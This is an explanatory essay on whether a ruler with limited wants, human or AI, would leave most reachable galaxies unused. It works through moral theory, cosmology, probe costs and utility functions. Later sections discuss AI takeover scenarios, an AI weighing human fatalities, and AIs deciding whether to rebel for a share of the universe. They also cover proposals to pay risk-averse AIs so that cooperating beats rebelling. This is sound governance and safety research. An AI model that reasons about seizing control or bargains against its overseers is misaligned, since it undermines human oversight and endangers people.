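# Would a ruler with limited wants leave most of the cosmos unused?

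## What does the argument say, and what must be true for it to work?

Suppose advanced AI gives a single person, a small group or an AI system lasting control of civilisation. Such a ruler might want only comfort, security and good lives for some favoured population, and a tiny share of the reachable universe could supply all of that. If value always increases in proportion to the resources used well, this ruler would forgo nearly all the value that civilisation could have had. This could happen without anyone being cruel or poor. Whether it would happen depends on what makes a future good, which is a question for moral philosophy, and on what someone with that much power would do, which is a question for psychology and politics.

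The ruler could be a decent one. In this scenario, ten billion people live around the Sun, on Earth and in nearby habitats, for as many centuries as they want. They are healthy and choose their own work and friends, and the ruler, who is fond of them, keeps the peace. Spacecraft could reach other stars, but the ruler has no use for those stars and forbids anyone else to go, so little changes for the next few billion years.

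Life in this realm resembles the "common-sense utopia" in *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The utopia has about a hundred billion people at any one time, living on and around an Earth that has become a natural paradise again. They are all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not hurt others, and they have no ruler. If scale matters, a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times better, even though many people would expect the smaller society to be about as good as a world could be. *No Easy Eutopia* adds that the smaller society's inhabitants might never notice the shortfall, because enlarging a society need not do anything for the people already in it.

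Past rulers never came near this position, because they needed other people and they died. AI could remove both limits. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that automated security and surveillance would let a regime survive without support from elites or the public. They add that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might gain a large enough advantage to determine the whole future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how such control could last. A ruler could train an AI to enforce a particular constitution, give it command of robot police and soldiers, store copies in many places, and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions' goals have not changed. The ruler might also live indefinitely, and might design later generations to approve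 of the regime. Little of this has to be in place at the start. A government that is sure of ten years in power can use them to secure twenty more, and then forty. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* likewise treats power gained through AI as likely to reinforce itself.

### The terms

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. It includes a star in another galaxy if a probe from Earth could get there. *Superintelligence 8*, a study guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, repeats his estimate that the endowment could support at least 10^58 simulated human lives.

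Attainable value is the value of the best future that people could realistically bring about with that endowment. Forethought sets extinction at 0 and the best realistic future at 1, and values any other future by finding a gamble between those two that is equally good. If a 30% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is as good as a guarantee of future F, then F is worth 0.3. Value is linear in resources if doubling the resources well used doubles the value at every scale. Two thriving galaxies would then be twice as good as one. With diminishing returns, the second galaxy would add less than the first.

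The remaining terms describe what a ruler wants. A want is satiable if a limited amount of resources meets it fully or almost fully. For example, good enough medicine would meet a wish never to be in pain again. An aim is scope-insensitive if its strength depends little or not at all on how many lives are at stake, like the aim of a donor who would pay the same to save two thousand birds as to save two hundred thousand. Self-regarding aims concern the ruler's own life, experiences, status or copies, such as a desire for admiration. Parochial aims concern only a favoured group, such as a desire for the happiness of only one nation.

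The argument works only if the ruler's wants can be fully met with limited resources, and even selfish or partisan wants can be boundless. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay, describes someone who would like 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Similarly, a ruler devoted to one nation could want as many members of that nation as physics allows.

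### Four premises

The surplus is what remains of the endowment after the ruler has met those satiable wants. The argument works only if four things are true.

1. Value is roughly linear in resources, all the way up to the size of the cosmic endowment.
2. The ruler's aims are limited, so that a small share of the endowment satisfies them.
3. The ruler lets nobody else use the surplus.
4. The arrangement lasts for most of the time in which anyone could have put the surplus to use.

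If all four premises hold, the ruler's share of attainable value is at most roughly the share of the endowment in use. Forethought puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 20 billion, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the attainable value. If any one premise is removed, the conclusion no longer follows.

If value isn't linear, the small society may already be nearly as good as a future can get. Forethought illustrates this with invented figures. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view where value has no upper limit, and 0.8 on a bounded view, where it does. Someone who holds the bounded view can accept everything else about the ruler and not be much troubled. Linear value also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense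 utopia, which many people will find hard to accept.

The argument requires the ruler's aims to be limited, because otherwise the ruler would have a use for the surplus. A ruler who wants as many happy lives as possible will settle every galaxy within reach, and so will a ruler who wants a shrine in each of them, although shrines may be worth very little. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would, in good enough conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful, in part because people today show little interest in discovering moral truths that might overturn what they already want.

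Writers often leave the third premise unstated, perhaps because it is easy to assume that if the ruler does not want something, nobody gets it. But a ruler who cares nothing for distant galaxies loses nothing by letting someone else have them. Forethought describes such a division in a world with many holders of power, where people who are content with common-sense utopia take the Milky Way, a group that wants the greatest total happiness takes every other accessible galaxy, and each side gets almost everything it hoped for. A sole ruler could agree to the same split and lose almost nothing, so the argument needs a reason why the ruler would refuse.

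Fear might lead a ruler to stop others from using the surplus. *How to make the future better*, another essay in the same series, estimates that a country able to claim unowned resources within the solar system alone might multiply its energy supply a billionfold and outgrow its rivals without a war. A ruler who understood this would be wary of independent settlers. Or there may be nobody else who wants the surplus, if the ruler has designed a population that shares the ruler's lack of interest in the stars. Limited wants also make bargaining harder than the two-sided example suggests, because others have nothing to offer a ruler who already has everything, so the ruler would have to give the surplus away.

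Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn use the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for a future in which the powerful spend at least a minute fraction of total resources on values that others hold and that take few resources to satisfy. They note that one extremely powerful actor with this trait would be enough to secure it. Such generosity works well for providing everyone with a decent income or relieving animal suffering, but much less well for linear value, which grows in proportion to the resources used. If a ruler gives a thousandth of the endowment to people who use it perfectly, they secure about a thousandth of attainable value. That is still some 20 million galaxies' worth, but the other 99.9% is lost. To save most of it, the ruler would have to give away nearly everything, though a ruler with limited wants might be no less satisfied as a result.

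The fourth premise fails if the ruler dies without a like-minded heir, loses control, changes their mind or hands over power. Later people could then use whatever was still within reach. Forethought allows that a dictator might cede power or reflect at length. But it expects a dictator to be inclined to hold on to power, and to reflect less than people in an open society, because a dictator never has to defend a moral view against anyone who disagrees. However, an immortal ruler has a very long time to become curious about other stars.

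### Idle, badly used or harmful

The claim that a dictator would "waste the universe" could mean that the dictator would leave the galaxies unused, fill them with something nearly worthless, or use them to do harm. The four premises support only the first of these conclusions.

On a linear view, the differences are enormous. Suppose again that the ruler keeps an ideal society in the Milky Way. If everything else stays idle, the future contains one galaxy's worth of value. If the ruler covers the other galaxies with monuments worth a millionth as much as the best use of the same matter, they add about 20,000 galaxies' worth, though the total is still only a millionth of what was possible. If the ruler instead uses a millionth of the endowment to create suffering as intense as the best lives are good, and leaves the rest of the other galaxies idle, the harm outweighs the Milky Way's happiness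 about 20,000 times over and the future is much worse than an empty one.

Evidence about a ruler's character therefore has to be judged by whether it makes him more or less likely to leave the universe unused. Vanity makes this less likely, because monuments can use any amount of matter. The effect of cruelty is less clear. Forethought warns that people likely to become global dictators are also more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. But torturing a few enemies takes almost no resources, so a cruel ruler could still leave the rest of the universe unused.

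### Where the idea comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing how to choose a superintelligent AI's goals, Bostrom remarked that there is "plenty to go around" even if the process wastes some of the endowment or accepts needless constraints. That is right if value levels off as resources grow, but wrong for anyone who measures value by adding up lives. If each person can use only so much, the natural use for the remainder is to create more people, and then no quantity of matter is enough. The 2020 paper on epsilon-magnanimity kept the book's optimism about the size of the endowment and emphasized making sure that weakly supported values get some share of it.

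Stein-Perlman's online essay *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (2021) draws the opposite lesson. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.) The essay imagines an offer of ten billion years of civilisation on Earth, with almost every life better than the best anyone has lived so far, on condition that nobody ever uses resources outside the solar system. Stein-Perlman thought that today's elites, or almost any other group of people, would accept, and that wiser versions of the same people would more likely see the deal as the greatest catastrophe ever. The people in charge in this example are kind and want ordinary things. The third premise appears in the offer as an explicit ban.

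The thought experiment is weaker evidence about a real ruler than it looks, because the people in it choose between the offer and the world as it is now. Their preference for paradise on Earth over the status quo is little evidence of what they would do if they could have both paradise and the stars, as a ruler with superintelligence could. The first reader to comment doubted that the confined paradise was likely or stable, since most visions of humanity's future have people spreading into space. Stein-Perlman has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed.

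Moorhouse and MacAskill's 2025 essays are more systematic. *No Easy Eutopia* sorts moral views by how hard they make it to reach a future with most of the attainable value. *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether people would aim for such a future anyway, or reach it by trade. Forethought lists concentrated power among the obstacles, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them has the right moral view. Small scale is only one of the flaws that concern them. On linear views, Forethought argues, the best uses of matter are probably far better than almost all others, so a civilisation could occupy every galaxy within reach and still miss most of the value by using them for the wrong things. A ruler who used every available resource would therefore meet one requirement for a near-best future, but might still fail the harder one of using those resources well.

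## How much would be left behind, and does delay matter?

The share of one part in 20 billion, for a ruler who stops at the Milky Way, depends on how far anything launched from Earth could ever travel. The expansion of space limits that distance. Because the expansion is speeding up, even light sent from Earth today will never reach sufficiently distant galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything inside this limit the affectable universe. Its edge is now 16.5 billion light years away, and it contains less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopaedia article on cosmology, gives the same boundary.

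### Counting galaxies, stars and lives

Ord estimated the number of galaxies inside the edge by multiplying the volume by their estimated density, roughly one galaxy per cube of space 10 million light years across. He got 17.5 billion and rounded up to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. Forethought uses 20 billion galaxies and 10^22 stars, the middle of Ord's range of 10^21 to 10^23 stars.

Other sources, such as *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about humanity's prospects under superintelligent AI, put the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. The figure comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, and it is lower than Ord's for two reasons. First, Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, of which there are about 170 billion in the observable universe according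 to *A Map of the Universe*. Ord's method also includes fainter ones and gives 400 billion for the same region, which accounts for a factor of a little over two. Second, they assumed probes that leave at 99% of the speed of light and then coast. Expansion gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes, so these probes get only about 13 billion light years from home, while light, which never slows, reaches the limit Ord uses. This difference in reach accounts for a factor of a little under two.

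The choice of count makes little difference to the argument. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures imply about 300 billion stars per bright galaxy, and therefore about 10^21 stars within reach. If all galaxies count equally, the ruler's share is as follows.

| What the ruler uses | Share of 20 billion galaxies (10^22 stars) | Share of 4 billion galaxies (about 10^21 stars) |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 in 10^22 | 1 in 10^21 |
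| One galaxy | 1 in 20 billion | 1 in 4 billion |
| A thousand galaxies | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 4 million |

Even the ruler with a thousand galaxies leaves more than 99.9999% of the endowment unused. Using 1% of it would take 200 million galaxies on the higher count and 40 million on the lower.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how many lives the endowment could support. He assumed between 10^18 and 10^20 reachable stars, far fewer than Forethought does. If a tenth of them had a planet supporting a billion people at a time for a billion years, about 10^35 people could each live for a century. Minds running on computers would need far fewer resources per life. With collectors around every star to power the computers, Bostrom estimated that they could perform at least 10^85 operations. At about 10^27 operations per life, that gives his figure of 10^58 simulated lives.

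These totals don't change the fractions in the table, because doubling the number of lives per star doubles both what the ruler has and what the ruler forgoes. But they do suggest that the table understates how much small societies leave unused. If a hundred billion people lived around the Sun at any one time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^18 lives in total. On Bostrom's figures, a single star could support about 10^38 simulated lives. If a simulated life is worth as much as a biological one, then common-sense utopia wastes nearly all of its own solar system, even before counting the other stars.

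The physical totals are also uncertain. According to Ord, about 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless. But stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy, so a civilisation that could use black holes this way could get far more from each star than Bostrom assumed. Because large regions of space have much the same contents, such errors mostly change the size of the whole endowment and leave the ruler's share about the same.

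### What claiming the rest would cost

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest that settling other galaxies would take too few resources to deter a ruler. Their plan starts with automated machines that dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up, and dismantling the whole planet takes about 31 years. The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so the probes need no fuel for the outward journey. Each probe consists of a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. It lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself, builds a new swarm and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach almost every star.

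The six hours in the paper's title are how long the swarm would have to power the launchers if the probes used fusion rockets. The probes would travel at 80% of the speed of light to about 760 million galaxies, with two probes for each. Antimatter rockets are more speculative, but they are so much lighter that probes could leave at 99% of the speed of light for all 4 billion galaxies, and the launches would use less than two and a half hours of the swarm's output. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launches would take thousands of years, which is still very little time for a ruler who expects to last for millions of years.

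If these designs work, the energy required is too small to explain why a ruler would leave the galaxies alone. The ruler would have to care too little about them to use a few hours of sunlight on them, or want them left empty.

A ruler with no use for distant galaxies might still want to occupy them. If probes take few resources to build and launch, dissidents could send them too. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group that left fast enough for the edge of the reachable universe could stay ahead of any pursuer forever. The surest way to stop such escapes is to get there first. They imagine "police probes" that sit quietly in each galaxy and prevent unauthorised settlement, even if the civilisation that sent them never wants to use the place. The ruler would then control the whole endowment and use almost none of it. It could fairly easily start using those galaxies later, because machines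 that can build things would already be there. But an order to start building can travel no faster than light, so it would have to be sent before the galaxy passed out of reach.

### What could put the galaxies out of reach

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a probe with the energy of a grenade. To be confident that one probe will arrive, a civilisation has to launch about

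R = e^(dAρ)

of them, where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. With their estimate of the dust, R is about 31 for the farthest galaxies. But the dust is in the exponent, so ten times as many grains would mean 31 to the power of ten, or nearly 10^15 probes for each galaxy. Slower probes would cope much better because the impacts are weaker. However, a probe launched at half the speed of light can reach only about 116 million galaxies, less than 3% of the number within reach at 99%.

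The machines also have to work after millions of years in empty space. If no machine can, the endowment shrinks to the Local Group, a gravitationally bound group of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The Milky Way and Andromeda are by far the largest. A ruler who filled the Milky Way would then use a substantial share of what was available, and the argument would apply only to rulers who wanted much less than a galaxy.

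Ord's boundary also assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. The measurements he cites fit that assumption to within about 10%. If the acceleration turned out to be temporary or a measurement error, the number of reachable galaxies would have no fixed limit, although most of their matter might decay before anyone arrived. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, which would leave any civilisation much less time.

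Other civilisations might reach part of the endowment first. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković expect two old, expanding civilisations to meet as near equals, because both will have reached the same physical limits on technology. They could fight, agree on a border or merge. A defender could also make invasion pointless by threatening to destroy the resources the invader came for.

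Neighbouring civilisations would shrink the endowment, but the ruler might still use only a tiny share of it. If only a thousandth of the galaxies were available to a civilisation from Earth, a ruler content with the Milky Way would use one part in 20 million of them. More importantly, neighbours might use the galaxies the ruler left. Forethought's figure of one part in 20 billion depends on nobody else putting the remaining galaxies to extremely good use. The loss from the ruler's lack of ambition would be much smaller than the table suggests if benevolent neighbours did so, and larger if neighbours filled those galaxies with suffering.

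### How long a ruler could wait

A ruler who delays using the galaxies does far less damage than one who never uses them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the best-known discussion of delay, Bostrom pointed out that every year without advanced technology and space settlement means losing all the happy lives that people could have been living during that time. Although this loss is enormous, he concluded that people who want the greatest total happiness should try to make eventual settlement as likely as possible, rather than as early as possible.

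The title has since changed meaning. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference article on the term, writers now typically use it for what is lost when an expansion fails or goes wrong, for example because an asteroid has wiped out humanity. A ruler who never lets anyone leave causes waste in this newer sense.

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that safety matters more than speed because delay loses only a tiny share of the affectable universe. Its volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year. The absolute loss is large, at three galaxies a year or thousands of stars every second, but Ord thinks the relative loss is what matters. Losing 1% of the volume would take 50 million years, so it would be worth waiting that long for any precaution that raised the chance of success by slightly more than 1%.

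Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* makes a similar calculation for an AI that has taken over. Keeping people alive would slow the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Greenblatt estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use, which fits Ord's rate of a fifth of a billionth per year. An impatient AI might still refuse to wait. One reader objected that a billionth of those resources could be a whole galaxy, and that an AI with only a slight preference for saving the Earth would choose the galaxy. Greenblatt agreed that some AIs might, but said the argument applies to an AI that cares enough to give up a fraction of that size.

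A tenth of the endowment would be out of reach after 500 to 600 million years. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the radius would have to shrink by about 3.5%, from 16.5 to about 15.9 billion light years. It now shrinks by one light year per year, and the rate falls slightly as space expands, so this would take a little under 600 million years. Ord's rounded figures, a loss of 2% after 100 million years and 20% after a billion, suggest about half a billion. After 10 billion years the loss is about 80%, and after 150 billion only the Local Group is still reachable.

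The fourth premise, that the arrangement lasts, is therefore very hard to satisfy. If a dynasty ignored the stars for a million years, about 200 times as long as recorded history, successors who were free to expand could still reach 99.98% of the endowment. Almost all of the loss comes from neglect that lasts hundreds of millions of years or never ends.

Delay has other drawbacks, and some could matter more. Armstrong and Sandberg note that a civilisation living around a few stars is vulnerable to a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst. If staying at home added even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction each year, the expected loss would be about five times that from the shrinking of the affectable universe. Delay also matters more if rivals are expanding from elsewhere, because whoever sets out first can claim more.

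Unused stars keep burning, but Ord thinks the lost starlight would hardly matter to a civilisation that could extract a reasonable fraction of the energy in ordinary matter, because starlight carries away so little of that energy. It would matter more to a civilisation that could use only starlight, though the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years.

### Saving matter for a colder universe

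There may even be a good reason to leave matter idle for a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed that astronomers see no aliens because advanced civilisations might be waiting for the universe to cool. They called this the "aestivation hypothesis", after the way some animals aestivate, or sleep through the hot season.

The reasoning starts from Landauer's principle, a law of physics under which erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Engineers can design computers that avoid most erasures, but correcting errors will always require some. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is the coldest natural place to dump waste heat, and it is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It will keep cooling for about 1.4 trillion years, then level off at roughly 10^-30 of a degree.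 The same energy would then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures as it does now.

On this calculation, a civilisation that waited could get more computation from the Earth's mass alone than it could by burning the whole observable universe today. A patient civilisation with one supercluster of galaxies could simulate far more lives than an impatient one that used every galaxy within reach. But the patient civilisation still has to send out its probes early. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilisation that expands to secure raw materials, leaves machines to guard them against latecomers, and then goes to sleep.

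The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson dispute the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of a computer's memory and into something else. The original calculation assumed that the disorder had to go into the background radiation, so the radiation's temperature determined how much energy erasure took. But the universe today is full of matter that is not yet as disordered as it could be, and this matter can absorb the disorder instead. For instance, heat flowing from a hot object to a cold one can drive an engine that clears the memory and moves the disorder into the cold object, without involving the background radiation. Each erased bit uses up one bit of the matter's remaining capacity for disorder, whatever the temperature, so waiting gains nothing.

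Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting could help, but only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Even then, it could build a large box, trap some of the background radiation inside and use that as a new place to put disorder. They add that the same reasoning applies to any project that uses up order, including galaxy-sized works of art. They caution that both sides' arguments rely on a simplified picture of the background radiation, and that a more realistic one might undermine both.

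If the objection is right, a ruler can't justify leaving galaxies idle today by saying they could be put to better use once the universe is colder. Even if the original hypothesis is right, it doesn't justify never sending probes, because unclaimed galaxies will drift out of reach long before the universe is cold enough.

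## Which kinds of wants leave resources unused?

A ruler who could claim every reachable galaxy using the energy the Sun emits in a few hours might still have no use for them. Diminishing returns leave resources unused only in combination with something else, such as a dislike of waiting or a sacrifice required to expand. Otherwise, a galaxy that adds very little is still worth taking.

### Five kinds of ruler

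Economists describe an agent's wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each amount of resources, with higher numbers for amounts the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose x is the number of star systems a ruler has, out of about 10^22 within reach. Five simple functions cover most of the possibilities.

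- With a hard cap, min(x, T), utility rises steadily up to T systems and then stops. If T is 10, the ruler has no use at all for an eleventh system.
- With a saturating curve, 1 − e^(−x/k), utility climbs towards 1 but never quite gets there. The constant k sets the pace: the ruler is 63% of the way after k systems, and 99.995% of the way after ten times k.
- With a logarithm, ln(1 + x), every doubling of a large x adds about 0.69, however large x already is.
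- With a square root, √x, the ruler needs four times as many systems to get twice the utility.
- With a straight line, x, every system adds as much as the first.

Only the hard cap and the saturating curve describe satiable wants. The logarithm and the square root have diminishing returns but no ceiling. A commenter on the online essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* pointed out that people with logarithmic utility from wealth, a common assumption, are insatiable because more wealth always adds something, even though returns diminish sharply.

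By that test the saturating ruler is insatiable too, since the curve never stops rising. In practice, the saturating and logarithmic rulers differ in how much they have left to gain. Suppose k is one star system and each ruler already has ten. All the other systems in reach would raise the saturating ruler's utility by less than 0.005%, but they would multiply the logarithmic ruler's by 21.

### What makes a ruler stop

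Suppose the ruler gives up a fixed amount of utility, c, to acquire each extra system. The ruler expands until one more system would add only c. On the logarithmic curve, a ruler with x systems gains about 1/x from one more, so it stops at x = 1/c, which is a million systems if c is a millionth. With the same c, the saturating ruler stops at about 14 systems, the square-root ruler stops at 250 billion (roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way), and the linear ruler takes everything.

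Even a small cost therefore makes a large difference. A logarithmic ruler who stops at a million systems uses only one part in 10^16 of the endowment. But if c is zero, neither the logarithmic ruler nor the saturating ruler ever stops. Only the ruler with a hard cap stops without a cost, and that ruler doesn't mind having the rest.

Energy is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Launching fusion-powered probes would take only about 1,700 kilowatt-hours for each star within their reach, on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that a single successful self-copying probe could start the whole expansion, so reaching more systems need not take much more from the ruler.

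A ruler who uses this energy to gain a star ends up with more resources. Anyone who prefers more resources to fewer will make that trade, however little the extra adds. So when expansion uses the same kind of resources it brings in, the ruler's choice to expand doesn't depend on how steeply returns diminish.

The drawback of using more resources has to come from something else the ruler cares about, such as effort, worry or risk. Bostrom lists reasons why a superintelligent AI with no rivals might choose not to develop a technology. It might have no use for the technology, or be too impatient to invest in it. Developing it might violate one of the AI's basic values or a binding promise. The AI might also fear that the technology would help rebels, or would make matters worse if its own regime collapsed. A human ruler could refuse to settle other galaxies for any of these reasons, and most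 of them would still apply if the probes took no resources to build or launch.

People tend to work less hard for a dollar once they are rich, because they dislike effort, but an AI might not share that dislike. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) points out that diminishing utility alone does not imply that an agent will work less as it gets richer. One can infer from such a utility function which gambles an agent prefers, but not how hard it will work. An AI that did not mind effort could be almost completely satisfied and still take every galaxy.

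Bostrom argues that even very limited goals could lead to unlimited expansion. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet and to build computers that work out how best to arrange it. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had 32 and that they all met the specification. Each check would add less than the last, but an agent that maximises expected utility would carry on unless it had something better to do. Uncertainty therefore turns a goal with a hard cap into one where the gains from more resources shrink but never reach zero. A ruler who wants ten star systems can never be quite sure of keeping them, so there is always some small chance that more defences would help.

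Such an agent would fill the universe with fortifications and checking equipment, which on a linear view of value would be almost as great a loss as leaving it idle. But Bostrom's argument requires an agent that acts on differences far too small for any person to notice. With k still at one star system, a saturating ruler with 100 systems could gain at most 4 × 10^−44 from everything else in the universe. Even brief boredom with the project would outweigh that gain. The argument is therefore more convincing for an AI designed to maximise something than for a human being.

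If a ruler has several wants, the hardest one to satisfy determines what happens to the surplus.

### Gambles and bargains

Satiable wants have a much clearer effect on how a ruler treats risk. Suppose a ruler with ten star systems can stake them all on a chance of winning the whole reachable universe, and will have nothing if it loses. For the saturating ruler, ten systems have a utility of 1 − e^(−10), or about 0.99995, the universe has a utility of almost exactly 1, and nothing has a utility of 0. The gamble's expected utility is therefore almost exactly the probability of winning, so the ruler should refuse unless that probability is above 99.995%. A linear ruler would accept any chance better than one in 10^21.

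The table gives the odds for all five rulers and the smallest guaranteed offer each would accept instead of an even chance of having everything.

| The ruler's utility | Chance of winning needed to stake ten systems on everything | Guaranteed offer worth as much as an even chance of everything |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at ten systems | No gamble is worth it | 5 systems |
| Saturating, with k at one system | 99.995% | 0.7 of a system |
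| Logarithm | 4.7% | 100 billion systems |
| Square root | 1 in 32 billion | A quarter of all systems |
| Straight line | 1 in 10^21 | Half of all systems |

The logarithmic ruler would take every system it could get without giving anything up, but it would also trade an even chance of the whole universe for a guaranteed share of less than half of the Milky Way. So a ruler who accepts little in a bargain may still use everything when there is no need to bargain.

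The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a saturating ruler who already has everything. To remove a risk of losing it all, this ruler would give away all but ten systems, as long as the risk was above one in 22,000. This makes the third premise, that the ruler lets nobody else use the surplus, less likely to hold. If would-be settlers had even a slim chance of overthrowing the regime, the ruler could offer them galaxies it scarcely values in exchange for peace. But the trade makes sense only if it makes the ruler safer, and having a billion galaxies might make the settlers far more dangerous.

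### AI systems that are easy to satisfy

Some researchers favor giving AI systems wants that can be fully satisfied, because such systems would be easier to bargain with. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI's decision to attack humanity would depend on how much utility it expected from attacking compared with cooperating. An AI that was unsure of winning would be less likely to succeed and would have less reason to try.

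How much people would have to offer an AI to keep it from rebelling depends on its utility function. Forethought imagines an AI that wants paperclips and values each one as much as the last. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of capturing the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Giving up that much would be a terrible loss, and it might give the AI the means to take the rest. The AI also might not believe the offer.

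Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to value money, computing power and other resources according to the saturating curve 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars. This is the same curve as before, with α in place of 1/k. In the main example α is 0.01, so k is $100. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. A successful rebellion would give it a utility of almost exactly 1, so it cooperates if

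0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

where x is the payment. About $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, people could pay this as a wage of about ten cents a day. The size of the universe makes no difference, because no amount of wealth can take the AI's utility above 1. An AI with unbounded utility, such as a logarithmic one, would always rebel for a large enough prize.

Small favours become cheap as well. Suppose doing a task would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI with linear utility would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while this one would want $1.99.

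An AI could be much harder to satisfy than this and still be affordable. With k at $1 million, it would be almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so it would treat everyday risks much as a linear agent does. It would still give up the rebellion for about $3.94 million. But if k were too small, the AI would be satisfied so quickly that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

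Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related proposal. If an AI has an unintended preference that takes few resources to satisfy, developers should consider satisfying it, as long as the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, stays useful and doesn't become more ambitious as a result. The paper argues that refusing would needlessly turn a cooperative AI into an adversary.

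Nobody knows whether such preferences would survive a real opportunity to seize the world, and developers can't safely create one as a test. Forethought reports early experiments in which risk aversion that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. An agent with a saturating curve is also hard to argue out of its caution. Some risk-averse agents would refuse a single bet but accept a long series of similar bets, which gives them a reason to reconsider their caution. An agent with a saturating curve would refuse the series too, and it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.

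These qualities would be a drawback if such an AI ended up ruling anyway. With k at $100, it would get 99.995% of its maximum possible utility from its first $1,000, so, like the ruler with ten star systems, it would have almost nothing to gain from the rest of the universe. The proposal also gives the least protection against the AIs most likely to become rulers, because the deals fail when an AI is more confident of winning than of being paid.

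Modest wants may still be worth this drawback. An AI with an unlimited desire for paperclips would refuse to share any galaxies, because it would want to fill them all with paperclips. An AI with modest wants would lose almost nothing by giving galaxies to anyone who asked. It also might not leave galaxies unused. Forethought expects such AIs to still prefer more resources to fewer, and suggests training them to work as hard when they have $1,000 as when they have $10. An AI trained this way might keep acquiring galaxies for immeasurably small gains.

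A ruler with a saturating curve can also have a positive reason to keep the universe empty. The curve flattens as things get better but gets exponentially steeper as they get worse. Forethought describes an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up an almost certain gain of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

A ruler might feel the same way about happiness and suffering. Suppose the ruler has ten flourishing star systems, and settling the rest might create enough suffering to outweigh the happiness of fifty such systems. Settlement could add at most e^(−10) to the ruler's utility, while the disaster would subtract about e^40. Out of concern for what might happen there, the ruler would therefore leave the other systems empty if the chance of disaster were above about 2 in 10^22.

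### Concern that does not grow with numbers

A benevolent ruler would have a use for every galaxy, as room for more happy people, only if its concern grows with the number of people. Suppose instead that its concern follows a saturating curve in which x counts people rather than star systems, and k is a billion. Ten billion happy people around one star would then give the ruler 99.995% of the satisfaction that any number of happy people could give. The ruler might spend all its time on those ten billion and still see no reason to settle another star.

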